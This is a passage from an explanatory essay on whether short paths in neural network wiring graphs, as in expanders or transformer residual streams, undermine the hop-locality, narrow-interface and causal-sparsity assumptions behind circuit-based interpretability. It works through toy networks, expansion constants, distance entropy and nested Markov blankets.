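# Do short paths between all units defeat locality assumptions in circuit-based interpretability?

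## Circuits, wiring graphs and three meanings of "local"

In circuit-based interpretability, researchers try to explain one behaviour of a trained artificial neural network, such as recognising dogs in photographs, by finding a small set of connected parts that produces it. This is a form of mechanistic interpretability, which explains what a network does by its internal computations and not only by its inputs and outputs. The approach works only if people can understand a small piece of a network without understanding all the rest. One objection is that this is impossible if a short chain of connections joins every part to every other part, because then no part is far from any other and "local" seems to mean nothing. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which of at least three assumptions "local" refers to.

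### The network as a graph

A neural network consists of units that pass numbers to one another. A unit is whatever an analyst chooses to treat as one node, such as a single neuron or an attention head (a component of language models that moves information from one word position to another). Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. The wiring graph has a node for each unit and a line for each connection that the architecture or the nonzero weights allow.

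The hop distance between two units is the smallest number of lines on a path between them, regardless of the direction in which signals run. For example, if A connects to C and C to E, but A does not connect to E, then A and E are two hops apart. The diameter is the largest hop distance in the graph. In a ring of six units it is three, the distance between opposite units. An expander is a sparse graph in which every set of up to half the nodes has many lines leaving it, and its diameter stays small even with millions of nodes. Hop distance and diameter don't depend on the weights, but influence does. Influence is how much one unit's value changes when another's changes. If raising A by 1 raises E by 0.2, the influence of A on E is 0.2.

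Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described these in terms of a residual stream, a running sum from which every component reads and to which every component adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum out. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer L is

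h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 encodes the input, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of layer k's attention heads and of its block of ordinary neurons. Whatever a head in layer 2 writes is therefore still a term in the sum that a head in layer 30 reads, and a wiring graph with heads as its units joins the two directly.

Single neurons are awkward units because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes one neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In another of the essay's examples, a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, so the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Many researchers therefore work with features instead. Barez and colleagues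 define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of a component's activations whose activity predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the network handles that concept. A feature is usually a direction, or weighted combination of neurons. InceptionV1's curve detectors, for example, are features that each respond to curved lines of one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels.

Changing the units changes the graph. Two neurons may be one hop apart while the features they contribute to are three hops apart, or the reverse. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If they are right, hop distance depends partly on the analyst's purposes, which makes it a weak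 basis for arguing for or against locality assumptions.

### What circuit researchers claim

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. Many of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features. In their simplest example, crude early curve detectors feed better ones in a later layer. The weights between early and later detectors of the same orientation are positive along the line of a curve, so short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one excite the later unit. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. A larger circuit, spread over four layers, has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. These pathways inhibit each other and then merge into units that respond to both orientations. Olah and colleagues claimed that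 people could read such algorithms off the weights, and that someone who understood a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

By 2025 the procedure had become more standard and relied less on reading weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the usual steps in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers choose a task and a set of inputs that exercise it. They treat the network as a directed graph without loops, whose nodes are most often attention heads and blocks of neurons. They then intervene on nodes and connections to find which are relevant, before trying to explain what each relevant one does. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, for instance by setting its value to zero. If a language model stops completing "the capital of France is" with "Paris" once a certain head is ablated, that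 head matters to the task.

Researchers test a finished circuit for three properties, all of which concern effects on behaviour. The circuit is faithful if it behaves much as the whole network does on the task, minimal if it contains no unnecessary nodes, and complete if no node outside it matters to the task. The wiring diagram was a large part of the evidence in 2020, but in the later procedure researchers use it mainly to list candidates, then choose among them by intervening on the network.

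### Three assumptions under one word

All of this work is local in a harmless sense. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook use "localization" as philosophers of biology do, to mean assigning a sub-function to a particular part of a system. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term the same way, saying that an explanation localises when it points to components or features. Neither usage involves distance, since a function can be located in two heads at opposite ends of a network.

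Three stronger assumptions are disputed. Hop locality is the assumption that units interact more when fewer hops separate them. A part of the network has a narrow interface if it exchanges little with the rest compared with what its units exchange among themselves. Causal sparsity means that a given behaviour depends on few units and connections, wherever they are in the network.

A network of six units is enough to distinguish the three meanings of "local". A and B each feed both C and D, and C and D each feed both E and F, for a total of eight connections. Each unit after the first layer sums its inputs. No two units are more than two hops apart. The wiring graph stays the same throughout the examples below, and only the weights change.

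If every connection has weight 0.25, raising A by 1 raises C, one hop away, by 0.25 and E, two hops away, by 0.125 (two routes, each contributing 0.0625). Influence falls with distance, so hop locality holds. But there is no narrow interface, because however the six units are split into two groups of at least two, at least four of the eight connections run between the groups. There is also no causal sparsity if the behaviour studied is the sum of E and F when A and B are both 1. Ablating any one unit halves that sum, and cutting any one connection reduces it by a quarter.

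The network can instead have two lanes, A→C→E and B→D→F, with weights of 3 along each lane and 0.01 on the four connections that cross between them. The weights inside each lane add up to 6 and those between the lanes to 0.04, so the interface between the lanes is very narrow. Hop locality fails because A moves E, two hops away, by about 9, but moves C and D, each one hop away, by only 3 and 0.01. Causal sparsity also fails for the sum of E and F, because each lane supplies half of the sum and removing any of the six units removes that half.

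To get causal sparsity alone, we keep both lanes at 3, raise A→D and C→F to 3, and leave B→C and D→E at 0.01. The behaviour is the value of E. When A and B are both 1, E is 9.09. The route A→C→E contributes 9 of that, so three units and two connections account for 99 per cent of the behaviour. Hop locality fails because A again changes E more than it changes C. The group A, C and E also has two outgoing connections as strong as the two inside it, and no other way of dividing the six units into two groups of three gives a better boundary.

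Causal sparsity depends on the behaviour as well as the network, so the same network can be causally sparse for some behaviours and not for others. In the two-lane network, a circuit of three units would have been enough for E alone.

### Which of them circuit work relies on

Circuit research openly assumes causal sparsity in its definitions and depends on that assumption. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes locating circuits as a search for a sparse subgraph that is sufficient to reproduce a specified behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe one main line of circuit research as a search for minimal sets of components that suffice for a behaviour.

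Sparsity is an assumption that could turn out to be false. Olah and colleagues mention a long tail of smaller connections into their curve detectors, beyond what they call the primary story. According to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), circuits are dense and hard to read when their nodes are raw components, because those components are polysemantic. The same behaviour may therefore depend on few features but many neurons, so anyone claiming that a circuit is sparse needs to say which units they mean.

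The literature is less explicit about narrow interfaces. Sharkey and colleagues say the field aims to decompose a network in order to "study its parts in isolation". Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. Both aims require parts whose interactions with the rest of the network are limited, or at least simple to describe. A circuit can be faithful for one task without meeting this requirement, since its units may also contribute to many other tasks on other inputs.

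*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses separate measurements for the two questions. The researchers trained transformers in which most weights are zero, found small circuits for simple tasks, and checked them by ablation. The size of these circuits bears on causal sparsity. For the circuits they interpreted by hand, the researchers also counted each component's total connections and how many of those belong to the circuit. The number of connections outside the circuit bears on the interface, and the researchers expected circuits to be easier to trace when that number is low.

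Hop locality is harder to find. The closest thing to it is in *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues write of "tightly linked features" and draw connections only between adjacent layers. The more natural reading is that the links are tight because their weights are large, and that the adjacent-layer rule follows from treating each neuron in InceptionV1 as taking its input from the previous layer. A critic could instead read this as a claim that interaction depends on proximity. The dog-head circuit spans several layers, and Olah and colleagues note that parts of a head also reach the later detectors by more direct routes.

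Work on transformers dropped the adjacent-layer rule. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* explains that layers read from the residual stream and write to it linearly, so an analyst can multiply out "virtual weights" between any two layers and study their interaction without stepping through the layers in between. Researchers who want proximity have to train for it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a method called brain-inspired modular training, which places neurons in a geometric space and encourages connections between neighbours. Researchers would have little reason to do this if ordinary training already arranged networks that way. Hop locality is thus mostly an assumption that critics attribute to circuit research. It is understandable that they do, because the other two assumptions would be easier to defend if hop locality were true.

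### Why distance seemed useful

The essay *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, by the AI alignment theorist John Wentworth, gives a general reason to want a notion of distance. In Wentworth's account, an abstraction of a thing keeps only the information about it that is relevant to things "far away". Someone who types "4+3" into a computer thinks of the machine as adding two numbers and ignores the voltages in the processor. This works because, a few microns from the circuitry that does the sum, the exact voltages matter only through the numbers they encode. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can likewise treat other stars as points, because at that range only each star's total mass and centre of mass matter.

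Wentworth makes this precise with a set of random variables. For each variable X, choose a set N of variables that count as nearby. A summary f(X) is adequate if it predicts everything outside N as well as X itself does:

P(S | f(X)) = P(S | X) for every set S of variables outside N

Averaging over the variables inside N removes their details. He adds a causal version for planning as well as prediction. It requires that setting X to any of the values that share a summary has the same effect on the distant variables, even if one also fixes some of those variables by hand. For example, someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the two ends of the trip separately because they affect each other only through the choice of highway and the rough time of reaching it.

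If neural networks had abstractions of this kind, an analyst could replace a large region with a short summary, which would be very close to a narrow interface, and study the remainder. But the definition gives no rule for choosing N. Wentworth says the choice may vary with the application and could be based on position in space or time, or on Markov blankets in a graphical model. (The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.) For a processor or a galaxy, the choice can be based on physical distance, but even there distance can mislead. A reader of the essay gave the example of row hammer, in which heavy use of one row of cells in a memory chip corrupts the data in neighbouring rows.

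A neural network has no such space, and using the wiring graph as the natural substitute makes Wentworth's test trivial for the six units. The Markov blanket of C contains A and B, which feed it, E and F, which it feeds, and D, which also feeds E and F. Since that covers the rest of the network, no unit is far away, and every summary of C passes the test, including a blank one. The problem comes from the choice of N. If "nearby" is defined by influence instead, the two-lane weights create an obvious boundary in the same graph.

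### The argument from short paths

The objection turns this kind of trouble into a general case against circuits. Written out in full, it runs as follows.

1. To explain a behaviour by a small part of a network, one must be able to ignore most of the rest or replace it with a summary.
2. What justifies ignoring the rest is distance: units far from the part matter little to it, or matter only through a summary.
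3. The relevant distance is hop distance in the wiring graph, because a network has no other built-in geometry.
4. The wiring graphs of trained networks are expanders, or have short paths for some other reason such as a residual stream, so no two units are more than a few hops apart.
5. Where a short path joins two units, one has an appreciable influence on the other.
6. From 3, 4 and 5: almost nothing in a network is far from anything else, and hop locality excludes almost no interactions.
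7. Without hop locality, networks have neither narrow interfaces nor causal sparsity. (The six-unit network shows that this does not follow from the definitions, so it needs support from some fact about trained networks.)
8. Therefore the small parts that circuit research picks out cannot explain what a network does.

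## How short paths make hop distance uninformative

Steps 4 and 6 of the argument depend on how hop distances behave in large graphs. In an expander, the diameter grows only logarithmically with the number of units, and nearly all pairs of units are almost the same distance apart. The distance between two units therefore gives only a little information about which pair they are. In ordinary transformers, hop distance is uninformative for a simpler reason unrelated to expanders.

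### Two definitions of an expander

An expander has few lines per unit but is hard to cut into large pieces. Kowalski (2021), in *Expander graphs*, a set of lecture notes, measures the second property with an expansion constant. For any set W of units, count the lines that have one end in W and the other outside it, and divide by the number of units in W. The expansion constant h is the smallest value of this ratio over all sets of up to half the units:

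h = min |E(W)| / |W|, over non-empty sets W with |W| ≤ n/2

Here E(W) is the set of lines leaving W, and n is the number of units. Any connected graph has h above zero, so strictly speaking the definition applies to a family of ever larger graphs. The family is an expander family if, however large the graphs become, no unit has more than a fixed number v of lines and h stays above a fixed positive number.

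Grids fail this test. Suppose 4,096 units form a 64 by 64 grid, each connects to its four neighbours, and the grid wraps around to join the top row to the bottom and the left column to the right. A band of 32 complete rows contains half the units, but only 128 connections leave it, so h is at most 128/2,048, or 1/16. In a grid of side m, a band of half the rows gives an upper bound of 4/m, which shrinks towards zero as the grid grows.

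The other definition uses eigenvalues. *Expander Graphs and Their Applications* (Hoory, Linial and Wigderson, 2006) states it for graphs in which every unit has the same number of lines, called the degree, d. Suppose each unit has a number, and one step replaces it with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. If all the units start with the same number, the step multiplies every number by d. Some uneven patterns also keep their shape, each multiplied by its own factor. These factors are the graph's eigenvalues, and the largest is d. If the second largest, λ_2, is close to d, then some uneven pattern shrinks only slightly at each step relative to the even one. On a grid, such a pattern is typically positive on one side and negative on the other, and it persists because few lines cross between the two sides.

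The difference d − λ_2 is the spectral gap. A family of graphs of fixed degree is an expander family exactly when the gap stays above a fixed positive number, because the gap and the expansion constant bound each other:

(d − λ_2)/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2d(d − λ_2))

The wrapped grid has a gap of about 0.0096. In the best large graphs of degree 8, λ_2 is about 2√7, or 5.29, so the gap is about 2.71 and h is at least 1.35. The gap is easier to use than h because standard algorithms compute eigenvalues quickly. Hoory and colleagues note that finding h exactly is computationally hard.

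Connecting units at random with a fixed degree of three or more almost always produces an expander, and simple rules can too. Hoory and colleagues describe Margulis's rule, which gives each position in a square array eight neighbours. The neighbours of (x, y) include (x + y, y) and (x, y + x), with the sums wrapping around at the edge. Applying this rule to the 64 by 64 grid keeps the same 4,096 units and changes only their connections. For example, the unit at (3, 10) now connects to (13, 10) and (3, 13).

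### Why the diameter is of order log n

Kowalski proves the bound on the diameter by letting two neighbourhoods grow until they meet.

1. Let B(r) be the set of units within r hops of a unit x, including x itself. As long as B(r) contains at most half the units, at least h|B(r)| lines leave it.
2. Each of those lines ends at a unit exactly r + 1 hops from x. At most v of them can end at the same unit, so the next hop reaches at least h|B(r)|/v new units.
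3. Therefore |B(r + 1)| ≥ (1 + h/v)|B(r)|. The neighbourhood grows by at least a constant factor per hop, and it contains half the units after at most R hops, where R is log(n/2)/log(1 + h/v) rounded up.
4. The same holds for any other unit y. After R hops each neighbourhood contains at least half the units, and one more hop takes the neighbourhood of x past half. Two sets whose sizes add up to more than n must share a unit, z.
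5. Going from x to z and then from z to y takes at most (R + 1) + R hops, so the diameter is at most 2R + 1.

With h and v fixed, 2R + 1 grows in proportion to log n. The maximum distance between units can't grow more slowly than that in any graph with a fixed limit on its degree, because a unit can reach at most 1 + v + v² + … + v^r units in r hops, and this total must be at least n to include every unit.

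The proof shows how the diameter grows, but it is a poor guide to the diameter of any particular network. For 4,096 units with v = 8 and h = 1.35, R is 49 and the bound is 99 hops, which is more than the true diameter of the wrapped grid, 64. *Expander Graph Propagation* (Deac, Lackenby and Veličković, 2022) quotes a sharper bound based on the spectral gap, which gives 18. The true diameter for a random graph of this size is 6, as the example below shows. Anyone who uses short paths to argue against locality in a network of known size should therefore measure the distances rather than rely on the theorem.

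Short paths also don't make a graph an expander. Kowalski gives the example of two groups joined by a single connection, where every unit connects to every other unit in its own group. The diameter is 3 however large the groups are, but cutting that one connection separates them. Step 4 of the argument requires only short paths, so it allows for such graphs. The difference between having short paths and being an expander matters for whether a network can have separate modules.

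### What Deep Expander Networks proved

In *Deep Expander Networks*, Prabhu, Varma and Namboodiri (2017) brought expander graphs into the design of neural networks. To save computation without losing accuracy, they built image classifiers in which each channel takes input from only D randomly chosen channels in the previous layer, and they fixed these connections before training. They supported the design with two theorems that seem to give a critic much of what is needed to argue that short paths defeat locality assumptions in circuit-based interpretability.

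According to one theorem, if an expander of degree D connects each layer of n units to the next, every output is "sensitive" to every input once the depth is of order log n. The proof is the one above with layers in place of hops. The set of units reachable from an input grows by a constant factor per layer until it covers half a layer. The set of units that lead to an output grows the same way going backwards. With enough layers the two sets meet in the middle, so a path runs from the input to the output.

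The proof doesn't use the weights, so it shows that a path exists but not that changing the input would change the output. In the six-unit network, suppose the connections A→C, C→E and A→D have weight 1 and D→E has weight −1. The contributions of the two paths from A to E then cancel, so raising A leaves E unchanged. Prabhu and colleagues put the point more carefully when they motivate the design, writing that each output must "at least have the capacity to be sensitive" to earlier features. In their abstract, however, they write that each node "influences" every node in a layer within logarithmically many steps. A reader who takes that word literally has accepted step 5 of the argument, which concerns influence, when the proof only supports step 4.

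The other theorem concerns the number of connections between a set S of a layer's inputs and a set T of its outputs. This number is about D|S||T|/n, which is what random wiring would produce on average. The result behind it is the expander mixing lemma, which Hoory and colleagues state with its margin of error:

| |E(S, T)| − d|S||T|/n | ≤ λ√(|S||T|)

Here E(S, T) is the set of connections from S to T, and λ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value other than d (and −d, for a graph made of two layers). The margin is too wide for the lemma to constrain sets as small as most circuits. With 4,096 units, degree 8 and λ = 5.29, the estimate for two sets of ten units is 0.2 connections, but the lemma allows anything from 0 to 53. For two sets of equal size, the estimate exceeds the margin only when each contains more than about 2,700 units, or two thirds of the network. The lemma therefore rules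 out large blocks with few connections between them, but a dozen units could still connect to one another far more densely than expected by chance.

In their supplementary proofs, Prabhu and colleagues use the same expression, D|S||T|/n, for the number of paths through a network of t layers, but it is correct only for a single layer. Each input starts D^t paths of length t, so the estimate should be D^t|S||T|/n. With D = 8, n = 4,096 and five layers, an average of eight paths join each input to each output. The corrected formula makes the network look even better connected than the original did, but it still doesn't account for weights.

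The experiments give some reason to think that these paths help a network perform its task as a whole. Prabhu and colleagues compared two versions of MobileNet, a compact image classifier, with equally few connections. One version had expander layers, and the other divided the channels into groups that did not exchange signals within a layer. At high sparsity, the expander version was over 4 per cent more accurate. The comparison doesn't show how many of the paths any one behaviour depends on.

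In *Graph Expansion in Pruned Recurrent Neural Network Layers Preserve Performance*, Kalra, Mitra and colleagues (2024) started with dense recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights and checked after each round whether the layers still met a spectral test for expansion. They report that accuracy stayed high while the layers passed the test and dropped sharply when further pruning made them fail. This suggests that a network can lose most of its weights and still have expander layers, which lends some support to step 4. It is weaker evidence that expansion preserves accuracy, because each round of pruning reduces expansion and also removes weights that the network may need for other reasons.

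### An example with 4,096 units

The wrapped grid and a random graph of degree 8 have the same number of units but spread them differently over hop distances. In the grid, a unit has 4 others at one hop, 8 at two, 12 at three, and so on. Counting the unit itself, 61 units lie within five hops, or 1.5 per cent of the network. The average distance is 32 hops and the maximum is 64.

In the random graph, a unit has eight neighbours, and each of those leads on to seven more. If these branches never met, there would be 8, 56, 392 and 2,744 units at one, two, three and four hops, for a total of 3,200, or 78 per cent of the other units. A fifth hop would add 19,208, which is more than the network contains. So the branches must start to meet, and they do so early enough to change the fourth count considerably. Tishby, Biham and colleagues (2022), in *The mean and variance of the distribution of shortest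 path lengths*, give a formula for random graphs of n units and degree c that takes this into account. The probability that two randomly chosen units are more than k hops apart is

P(L > k) = exp(−c[(c − 1)^k − 1] / [(c − 2)n])

The table gives the expected number of units at each distance from a given unit.

| Hops | Wrapped grid | Random graph if branches never met | Random graph by the formula |
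|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 56 | 55 |
| 3 | 12 | 392 | 368 |
| 4 | 16 | 2,744 | 1,789 |
| 5 | 20 | more than remain | 1,858 |
| 6 | 24 | none left | 17 |
| 7 to 64 | 4,011 | none left | 0 |

Of the other units, 54 per cent are within four hops and 99.6 per cent are within five. *The distribution of eccentricities in random regular graphs* (Lev-Ari, Biham and Katzav, 2026) derives the distance from a unit to the unit farthest from it. For a graph of this size and degree, the formula gives six hops for practically every unit, so no unit is noticeably more central or more remote than the rest.

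The contrast between the grid and the random graph comes mainly from how the lines are arranged, not from how many each unit has. Adding the diagonals raises the grid from four lines per unit to eight, the same as the random graph. Each unit then has 121 units within five hops, including itself, which is still only 3 per cent of the network, and its farthest unit is 32 hops away.

### How much hop distance can reveal

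Entropy puts a number on the contrast. If p_k is the share of pairs that are k hops apart, the entropy of hop distance is

H(L) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

The entropy of the hop distance is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the distance between a randomly chosen pair of units. It is 5.72 bits for the wrapped grid, 4.75 for the grid with diagonals and 1.49 for the random graph.

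These figures limit what anyone can learn about interaction from distance. Let Y be any measure of how two units interact, such as the influence of one on the other. The information that L carries about Y is the mutual information

I(L; Y) = H(L) − H(L | Y) ≤ H(L)

where H(L | Y) is the uncertainty about distance that remains once Y is known. That uncertainty can't be negative, so the information can't exceed H(L). In the random graph, someone who learns the distance between two units therefore gains on average at most 1.49 bits about their interaction, whatever the weights are.

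The difference in entropy between the two kinds of graph grows with size. Doubling the side of the grid adds about one bit of entropy, so a 1,024 by 1,024 grid has about 9.72 bits. A random graph seven times larger has almost the same distribution of distances, shifted up by one hop. At 1.4 million units, the average distance has risen from 4.3 to 7.3 hops, but the entropy is still about 1.49 bits.

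Tishby and colleagues show why. Apart from very small graphs, the variance of the distance is about

Var(L) ≈ π²/(6[ln(c − 1)]²) + 1/12

which doesn't depend on n. A standard inequality says that a whole-number quantity with variance σ² has an entropy of at most ½ log₂(2πe(σ² + 1/12)). This gives a limit of about 1.7 bits for degree 8 and just under 3 bits for degree 3, however many units the graph has.

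Other expanders behave similarly, with a limit that depends on h and v. The proof of the diameter bound showed that a unit's neighbourhood grows by at least a constant factor per hop until it contains half the units. After that, at most half the units remain unreached, so at least h lines per unreached unit lead into the neighbourhood, and the unreached set shrinks by at least a constant factor with each further hop. Most units therefore lie within a few hops of the distance at which the neighbourhood contains half the units. Because distance is the same in both directions, this halfway distance must be nearly the same for most starting units.

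Hop distance can still carry information in an expander. The limit stays bounded as n grows, but it doesn't fall to zero, and 1.49 bits can be enough to settle a yes-or-no question. Suppose that two units in the random graph interact if and only if they are at most four hops apart. Distance would then predict every case correctly, even though 54 per cent of pairs interact and 46 per cent don't. Nobody has a reason to expect a trained network to work like this, but the entropy doesn't exclude it. Short paths do rule out a fine scale of distance. An analyst could compare interaction at 5, 20 and 50 hops in the grid, but almost all pairs in the random graph are three, four or five hops apart.

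Direct neighbours also remain distinguishable. They make up only 0.2 per cent of pairs, so whether a pair is adjacent contributes only 0.02 bits to the average. But for someone studying one unit, the wiring graph reduces the candidates for a direct connection from 4,095 to 8, and it would still give 8 candidates in a network of a million units. Step 6 of the argument, that hop locality excludes almost no interactions, is therefore true if "local" means within five hops but not if it means directly connected. In the latter sense, hop locality excludes 99.8 per cent of pairs, which makes it a strong claim that could easily be false.

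Wentworth's account of abstraction relies on some variables being far apart, so in 2021 he expected random graphs, whose nodes almost never are, to abstract badly. His simulation on such graphs went better than he expected. He also thought random graphs were a poor model of most physical systems, because physical space makes it hard for large numbers of variables to interact across so few steps. This argument applies less to neural networks, because their designers can connect any two units.

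### Layered networks and transformers

Real networks have layers, which the random graph leaves out. In a network without skip connections (links that bypass one or more layers), every connection joins neighbouring layers. If those layers are fully connected, a unit in layer 3 is always four hops from a unit in layer 7, and two units in the same layer are always two hops apart, by way of any unit in a neighbouring layer. Hop distance then depends only on which layers the two units are in. Hop locality could still mean that nearby layers interact more than distant ones, but it could not help an analyst divide a layer into parts, because all pairs of units within the layer are equally far apart.

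Wiring is more informative when layers are sparse, at least over short distances. With 4,096 units per layer and eight outgoing connections per unit, an input can reach at most 8 units in the next layer, 64 in the one after and 512 in the one after that. The wiring therefore rules out a forward path between more than 98 per cent of unit pairs two layers apart. The theorem about sensitivity applies only to networks deep enough for an input to reach every unit in a layer.

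In a dense transformer, hop distance doesn't even reflect how many layers separate two components, because the residual stream puts each component one hop from every later one. Heads in the same layer don't read each other's output and are two hops apart. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 97 per cent of pairs of heads are one hop apart and 3 per cent are two hops apart. Hop distance therefore has an entropy of 0.20 bits, all of which is information about whether two heads share a layer. The argument that hop distance is uninformative here doesn't need expanders.

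An analyst could also draw the residual stream as a node with a line to every component. All pairs of components would then be two hops apart. Deac and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement in graph neural networks, which pass messages along the lines of a graph. Some designers of those networks add a "master node" that connects to every other node, so that no two nodes are more than two hops apart. Deac and colleagues object that this node becomes a bottleneck, because it has to combine information from so many others. Hop distance doesn't measure how much information a path can carry, so it misses this bottleneck.

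The expander argument therefore matters most for networks with sparse weights, when the units are single neurons and residual channels. Each unit has few connections, so two units are not automatically one hop apart. Random wiring would make such a network an expander, but training may favour some connections over others. Researchers have to check the nonzero weights of each network to see whether distances are as short as they would be in a random graph.

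## Whether short paths also rule out separate modules

Step 7 of the argument is that short distances imply wide interfaces, so if every unit is near every other, every part of the network must exchange a lot with the rest. For the wiring graph, this follows if the network is an expander, but short paths alone are not enough. Kowalski's example of two groups joined by a single connection has short paths but a narrow interface. Sparse graphs with a diameter of order log n can have the same problem.

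### Short paths through a one-line interface

A binary tree is the simplest case. Suppose it has twelve levels, with each unit above the bottom level connected to two units below it, for a total of 4,095 units. The longest path takes 22 hops, from the bottom level up to the top and down the other side. Each further level roughly doubles the number of units but adds only two hops, so the diameter is of order log n. But cutting one of the two connections at the top separates 2,047 units from the other 2,048. The expansion constant h is therefore at most 1/2,047.

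Trees have many such weak points, and few people would expect a trained network to look like one. A better example is two random graphs, each with 2,048 units of degree 8, joined by a single line. Each half is as hard to cut as any random graph. By the formula of Tishby and colleagues, two units are on average 4.0 hops apart if they are in the same half and 9.0 if they are not, and the diameter is at most 13. The diameter stays logarithmic in the size of the halves as they grow, because a route between them needs at most a logarithmic number of hops within each half and one hop across the joining line. But only that one line connects the halves, which contain 8,192 lines each.

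Hop distance is informative again in this network. More than 99 per cent of pairs within five hops of each other are in the same half, so an analyst could recover the two modules from the distances alone.

Real networks can also have both modules and short paths. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*, a study of a worm's wiring, even lists short average paths among the possible reasons why nervous systems have modules.

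### How boundaries grow with size

Expansion excludes these cases because it applies to every set of units, including the one that an adversary would choose. In a graph of degree d, the number of lines leaving a set W satisfies

|E(W)| ≥ (d − λ_2)|W|(n − |W|)/n

The table compares this lower bound for the random graph of 4,096 units with the 64 by 64 grid. The grid includes diagonals, so both graphs have eight lines per unit.

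| Units in the region | Lines leaving a square region of the grid | Per unit | Lower bound for any region of the random graph | Per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 92 | 1.44 | 171 | 2.67 |
| 256 | 188 | 0.73 | 650 | 2.54 |
| 1,024 | 380 | 0.37 | 2,080 | 2.03 |

A square of side s contains s² units, but only 12s − 4 lines leave it. As the square grows, its boundary shrinks relative to its contents, so someone studying a large region can treat the exchange across its edge as a small correction. In the random graph, at least two lines per unit leave every region of 1,024 units.

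Small groups of units are not well separated either. A large random graph has few short loops, so if each unit has eight connections, a connected group of ten usually has nine connections inside the group and 62 to units outside it. A circuit of that size in an expander would have far more connections to the rest of the network than within itself.

The argument so far counts connections but ignores their weights. An expander can still have narrow interfaces if training makes the boundary connections weak enough, as in the two-lane network of six units. The bound is also irrelevant to causal sparsity.

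### Room for nested Markov blankets

Wentworth uses boundaries of this kind in a result about information over long distances, which he calls the telephone theorem after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. It concerns a nested sequence of Markov blankets, here drawn around groups of variables: for anyone who knows a blanket's values, the inside provides no further information about the outside. Let M_0 be the variables at the centre and M_1, M_2 and so on the successive blankets. Each blanket depends on M_0 only through the one before it, so the information about M_0 can't increase along the way:

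I(M_0; M_1) ≥ I(M_0; M_2) ≥ I(M_0; M_3) ≥ … ≥ 0

A sequence that never rises and can't fall below zero must level off. Far enough out, the blankets therefore pass on almost perfectly whatever information is left. Wentworth shows that perfect transmission requires a deterministic constraint, meaning that some quantity computed from one blanket always equals a quantity computed from the next:

f_k(M_k) = f_{k+1}(M_{k+1})

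For a sealed box of gas, the blankets can be the states of all the molecules at successive moments. Energy, volume and the number of molecules stay constant, while all other information about the starting state is eventually lost. These constant quantities are the kind of summary that Wentworth looks for in his account of abstraction.

The theorem describes the limit of a long sequence of blankets, and short paths leave no room for one. Suppose each unit interacts directly only with its neighbours, and no two blankets share a unit. Every path from x to y must then pass through a different unit in each blanket between them, so if x and y are L hops apart, at most L − 1 blankets fit. The wrapped grid without diagonals has room for up to 63. The random graph has room for at most five, and for most pairs only three or four. In any expander the number is of order log n. If each blanket passed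 on 90 per cent of the information it received, 0.1 per cent would remain after 63 blankets, but 59 per cent after five.

Blankets in an expander are also large compared with what they enclose. In the random graph, the units exactly one, two, three and four hops from a given unit form blankets of 8, 55, 368 and 1,789 units, which enclose 1, 9, 64 and 432 units. Choosing the blanket more carefully helps only a little. Every line leaving the inside must end in the blanket, and each unit there can receive at most eight lines, so a blanket around 1,024 units needs at least 260 units. In the grid, by contrast, 80 units can enclose 761.

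A logarithmic diameter limits how many blankets fit between two units, while expansion makes those blankets large. The binary tree shows only the first effect. At most 21 blankets fit between any two of its units, but each can consist of a single unit, which severely limits what can pass. Even a large blanket may transmit only a low-dimensional summary, depending on the weights.

Detail can also survive over long distances when blankets grow. Wentworth describes someone who cuts two strings to match the length of one, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of variance σ² at every cut. After many rounds, no single string matches the original length well, but the average of the 2^k strings in round k has an error of variance σ²(1 − 2^(−k)), which never exceeds σ². Redundant copies can therefore preserve information that each separate chain would lose, and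 blankets that grow by a constant factor have room for the copies.

Transformers do contain a fairly long sequence of blankets. The residual stream after each layer, taken at all word positions together, screens the earlier layers from the later ones, so a model with 32 layers has about 32 nested blankets. An analyst finds them by treating the state of the stream as a unit, whereas a graph of heads would show only direct connections between layers. But each blanket is as wide as the whole stream, and the blankets divide the network only by depth, not into modules within a layer.

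### Apparent modules in random graphs

Researchers often look for modules by dividing a graph into groups and calculating a modularity score, Q:

Q = Σ [e(A)/m − (vol(A)/2m)²], summed over the groups A

Here m is the number of lines in the graph, e(A) is the number inside group A, and vol(A) is the sum of the degrees of its units. Q is the share of lines inside groups minus the share expected there under random wiring with the same degrees. Dividing the joined random graphs at their single connecting line gives a Q just under 0.5, because all but one of the lines are inside the halves and half would be expected there under random wiring.

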